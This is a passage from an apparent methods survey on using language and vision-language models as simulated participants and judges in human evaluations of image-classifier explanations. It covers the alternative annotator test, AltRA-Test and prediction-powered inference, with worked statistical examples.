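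Six out of nine is weak evidence. If each outcome were a coin toss, a single model would get at least six right about a quarter of the time, and testing seven models in several configurations made it more likely that at least one would do so by chance. The human results were also already public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Statistical significance also means something different when a model replaces human raters. Recruiting more people gives a better estimate of how people in general respond, whereas running one model more often only gives a better estimate of that model's average answer. With enough runs, any tiny difference becomes significant. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues used as many simulated participants as the original study had real ones, which is a sensible convention, but the runs still aren't equivalent to separate people.

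Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used simulated users on a much larger scale, to rank concept explanations of text classifiers. They measured simulatability, which is how often someone who has studied a classifier can predict its output:

1. The simulated user, usually GPT-4o mini, received a description of the task and could also receive a list of the concepts that mattered for each class.
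2. In most conditions, it then studied example texts with the classifier's answers, with or without the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicted the classifier's answers for new texts. It saw no explanations at this stage, because they could give the answer away.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 configurations for about $7, more than any human study could test. Yet they state that simulated users do not replace studies with real people, and present their results as an approximation that could motivate such studies. As evidence that simulated and human conclusions tend to agree, they cite work by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, which covers one human study and two kinds of written explanation.

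Neither study used images, and a VLM in an image study would have advantages that most participants lack. It may already know the bird species, and it can easily tally class numbers, which was the likely shortcut in Davoodi and colleagues' decision-guessing task. An explanation could therefore be very useful to a VLM but useless to a person. Simulated participants would need to predict the outcome of a whole study, so checking the VLM's answers on single items isn't enough. A researcher would have to collect past human studies of image explanations and check how often simulating them produces the same winner. Until someone has done this, simulated participants are best kept for pilot work, such as finding confusing instructions before recruiting people.

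### Automatic scores that help people

A model can also assist the people in a study instead of standing in for them. Participants in *Believing without Seeing* had to decide whether a VLM's answer to a question about a photograph was right. They could read the VLM's explanation but not see the photograph, as might happen to a blind user. The researchers tested whether an automatic quality score shown beside the explanation would help. The score multiplies two numbers:

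- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's visual details that hold up. GPT-4o (2024) turns the details into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the photograph.
- Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports only the chosen answer. A language model hides any mention of the possible answers, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each of them. The figure for the chosen answer, divided by the sum for all the answers, is the contrastiveness.

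In one example, a VLM answered that a photograph showed noon, citing a clock and the shadows, but the right answer was afternoon. The explanation had a visual fidelity of 0.50. It supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, which gave a contrastiveness of 0.57. The product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness is about 0.29, a warning not to trust the answer.

Showing participants the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The two scores had agreed only moderately with experts' ratings, so a score can help people without closely reproducing human judgements. The researchers know the product helped because they measured people's decisions.

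The gain may not hold for other models or photographs. For GPT-4o's answers about photographs taken by blind people, the product was on average slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The task also differs from judging an image classifier's explanation, where the user can normally see the picture.

### People and part-based bird explanations

The pilot study in *Keeping Parts Honest* compared four kinds of explanations of image classifiers on bird photographs. One kind came from the researchers' own classifier, IsoPartFormer, which processes each part of the bird separately to keep out evidence from the rest of the image. The 33 participants picked the true species from four candidates, and the researchers also recorded how often participants predicted the classifier's decision.

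| Explanation | True class picked (%) | Classifier's decision predicted (%) | Faithfulness (rank correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM (a heatmap) | 40.4 | 38.4 | not given |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 | 0.34 |

The last column needs no human judgement because it compares the importance that an explanation gives each part of the image with the effect of removing that part.

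IsoPartFormer came first in every column, but each human percentage is based on 99 answers and has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. PDiscoFormer's explanations were more faithful than ProtoViT's, and its parts were more consistent across images, yet participants did worse with PDiscoFormer, picking the true class no more often than by guessing. Someone who had only the automatic measures would probably have expected participants to do better with PDiscoFormer. The sample is too small to make much of this one reversal, but a researcher can find such a result only by testing people.

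### The alternative annotator test

For labels and ratings, a model could in principle take over the work. Since kappa has no fixed pass mark, the researcher needs another rule for deciding whether it may. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each human rater in turn:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same sample.
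2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. The model's advantage probability is the proportion of items on which its share is at least as high as the person's. The person's advantage probability is the reverse. Ties count for both.
4. The researcher subtracts a cost margin, ε, from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
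5. A paired t-test shows whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced one. If so, the model beats that person.
6. The researcher repeats this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats, and a rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

For ratings on a scale, the second step uses the distance between scores instead of exact agreement.

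In a constructed example, three people and a judge label 100 prototype pairs as similar or dissimilar. The people are unanimous on 67 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on 8 of those. On the other 33 pairs, two people outvote the third. The judge agrees with the majority on 26 of these pairs and with the third person on 7.

The judge loses to a rater only on pairs where all three raters agree and the judge differs, so it loses the same 8 pairs to each of them. It beats a rater on pairs where the other two raters both disagree with that rater and the judge matches them. All remaining pairs are ties.

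| Person left out | Judge closer (pairs) | Person closer (pairs) | Judge's advantage probability | Person's advantage probability | p-value with ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 14 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Rater B | 9 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| Rater C | 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The judge beats raters A and B, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes. Without the cost margin, it would have beaten none of the raters. A pass therefore means the judge is not much worse than a typical rater, after allowing for its low cost.

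Passing the test also doesn't rule out a systematic error. In the example, the judge differs from the majority on 8 + 7 = 15 pairs. If it wrongly calls all 15 similar, it overstates the similarity rate by 15 points, yet every number in the table stays the same. A judge could therefore pass and still be unfit to measure how many prototype matches people accept.

Calderon and colleagues tried their test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. In one dataset, six skilled annotators had scored images of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none, although their correlations with the human scores were fairly close, at 0.73 and 0.67. All the models that could read images passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on shape features, such as an irregular border. A single result for lesion scoring would have hidden this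 difference, so it would be sensible to test prototypes separately for body part, colour, pattern and shape.

Very uneven labels can also make a pass misleading. When people scored the factual consistency of text summaries, 89% of their scores were 5. Mistral 7B passed on consistency mainly because it also gave nearly everything a 5. Its correlation with people across all the qualities they scored was just 0.12. Similarly, if people almost always reject an explanation method's matches, a model could pass by rejecting nearly all of them. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

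### When different people label different items

The t-test needs at least 30 items per person, and crowdworkers may do far fewer. In Davoodi and colleagues' study, for example, a worker who completed one batch gave eight answers, excluding validation items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one label per item instead of one person.

Software draws a random sample of the items, picks three human labels for each and calculates how well they agree. It then swaps one of the three for the model's label, recalculates the agreement and repeats the whole process 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, any drop in agreement is smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement. If people agree at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.50, so any drop must be smaller than 0.05. Davoodi and colleagues' published answers, with three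 workers per batch, are in the right form for this test.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a step-by-step prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95, but this overstates their performance because the same items were used both to choose the prompt and to judge the result.

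Results on the image datasets varied greatly with the task. For CIFAR-10H, people labelled what was visible in small photographs whose correct labels are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person (94%) passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. By contrast, no model passed on a set of expert judgements of image captions. The experts' agreement was 0.87, so a model could lower it by only 0.013 and still pass. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026), lowered it to 0.85.

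Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. On one set of preferences between generated images, human agreement was 0.12, so there was little agreement for a model to preserve. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend collecting better human labels first if agreement is under 0.2.

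### Correcting the judge with human labels

Both tests end in a yes or no. Often the researcher needs only one number, such as the share of matches that people would accept, and can get it without trusting the judge at all. In prediction-powered inference, people label a small random sample, the judge labels that sample and a much larger one, and the human labels show how far to correct the judge. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the basic form as the average prediction plus a correction for bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more flexible version, which for similarity rates is

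estimate = λ × *J*ₙₑᵥᵥ + (*H* − λ × *J*)

*J*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the judge's similarity rate on the new pairs, *J* is its rate on the human-labelled pairs, and *H* is the human rate on those same pairs. The weight λ sets how much the judge counts. At λ = 1 the formula applies the full correction, and at λ = 0 it returns *H*.

In the constructed example from the first section, people called 40 of 100 pairs similar and the judge called 60 similar. If the judge then calls 62% of 2,000 further pairs similar, the full correction subtracts its 20-point excess on the first 100 pairs. The corrected estimate is 0.62 + (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.42, or 42%.

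The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 100 pairs. The standard errors show whether the judge's labels have helped.

1. With the 100 human labels alone, the variance of a label is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The standard error is √(0.24 / 100) = 0.049.
2. With the full correction, what matters is the difference between the human label and the judge's. People and the judge agreed on 70 pairs, the judge alone said "similar" on 25, and people alone said it on 5. The variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26. The judge's 2,000 new labels add a little more, and the standard error is √(0.26 / 100 + 0.24 / 2,000) = 0.052.
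3. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels vary together. Both said "similar" on 35 pairs, so their covariance is 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.11. The best λ is 0.11 / (0.24 × 1.05) = 0.44, where 1.05 is 1 + 100 / 2,000. The standard error is then √(0.24 / 100 − 0.11² / (0.24 × 100 × 1.05)) = 0.044.

| Labels used | Estimated similarity rate (%) | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
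| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge only, 2,000 pairs | 62.0 | 0.011 | does not apply, because the estimate is biased |
| People only, 100 pairs | 40.0 | 0.049 | 100 |
| Both, full correction | 42.0 | 0.052 | 88 |
| Both, best weight | 40.9 | 0.044 | 125 |

Using the judge's labels alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but the estimate is biased. The full correction removes the bias but is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. With the best weight, 2,000 labels from the judge add as much precision as about 25 human labels. Even an unlimited supply would raise the total only from the equivalent of 125 human labels to 127, so a judge with a kappa of 0.42 saves little human work, however cheap its labels are.

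A better judge would save much more. If it labelled pairs similar as often as people do and agreed with them at a kappa of 0.8, the same 100 human labels and 2,000 judge labels would be worth about 256 human labels.

The correction also changes which judge to prefer. Without it, the second judge from the first section gives the better estimate despite a kappa of only 0.38, because it doesn't overstate similarity. After weighting, that judge's 2,000 labels bring the total to only about 115, compared with 125 for the biased judge. The formula removes a constant bias, so the choice depends on how well a judge's labels track the human ones from pair to pair.

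*PPI++* (2023) introduced this weighting and reports that it is essentially never worse than using human labels alone or applying the full correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method stays valid even with a poor predictor, because it never treats the predictions as the truth. A poor judge saves less work. The guarantee requires the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the rest, so labels for bird pairs can't correct a judge's errors on cars.

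For the same reason, each explanation method needs its own human labels. If two methods each have 100 human labels and 2,000 judge labels, and each method's estimate has a standard error of 0.044, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 12 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst methods in the human similarity study. Distinguishing methods 5 points apart would take several times as many human labels or a much better judge.

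### Experts and groups of raters

All these procedures treat the chosen raters' answers as the target, so someone has to choose the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible. If only one expert is available, they suggest treating that person's labels as correct and comparing the model with less expert people. For explanations of a chest X-ray classifier, a radiologist could label 100 pairs, and the model would have to match those labels about as well as medical students do. Calderon and colleagues warn that this method is easy to abuse, because any model can look good if the people it is compared with are poor raters.

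Calderon and colleagues' cost margin is harder to defend when the human raters are experts. It is largest, at 0.2, where human labels are most expensive, but mistakes in those cases often do the most harm. Researchers may choose another margin if they can justify it, and may demand a higher winning rate when the stakes are high. For medical explanations, a smaller margin would usually be easier to defend. The *AltRA-Test* rule avoids part of this problem by tying the permitted loss to human disagreement, so it is strictest where people agree most.

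A model can also match a pool of raters overall but fail to match one group within it. Omar and colleagues tested this on a text task, rating chatbot safety, with raters sorted into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B (2025) passed in every group. The other three failed with Latinx raters. Researchers who rate explanations for a mixed audience could run the same check on birdwatchers and laypeople. The check requires at least three labels per item from each group, so it multiplies the human work.

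Raters with the same instructions can set different standards for a model judge to meet. In the study of idioms and irrelevant images, Omar and colleagues ran the alternative annotator test against two groups of three people. One group knew the purpose of the study and had experience with the task, while the other had only the guidelines. No judge passed against the experienced group with any prompt, in 52 attempts. Against the other group, two of the 13 judges passed with the recommended margin, and seven passed with a margin of 0.2. The groups labelled different sentences, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a report that a judge passed is incomplete unless it describes the raters used in the test.

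### When to test again

A pass applies only to the judge, prompt, set of images and group of raters tested. If the researcher changes only the judge or the prompt, they can reuse the old human labels and repeat the test with little effort. Such changes include a new model version, a different image size or an added heatmap. However, the final check should use labelled pairs that the researcher did not use to choose the prompt. Published labels carry a further risk, because a newer model may have been trained on them.

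New images, explanation methods or raters require new human labels. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately, correcting for all the comparisons together, and reporting the number of domains in which the model passed. Seven explanation methods with three raters each would require 21 comparisons.

Whether a judge is worth using depends on how much human labelling a new test of it requires. Labelling 100 pairs three times takes 300 human answers. That is 5% of the 6,000 answers the judge would replace in a study of 2,000 pairs, but two-thirds of the 450 it would replace in a study of 150 pairs.
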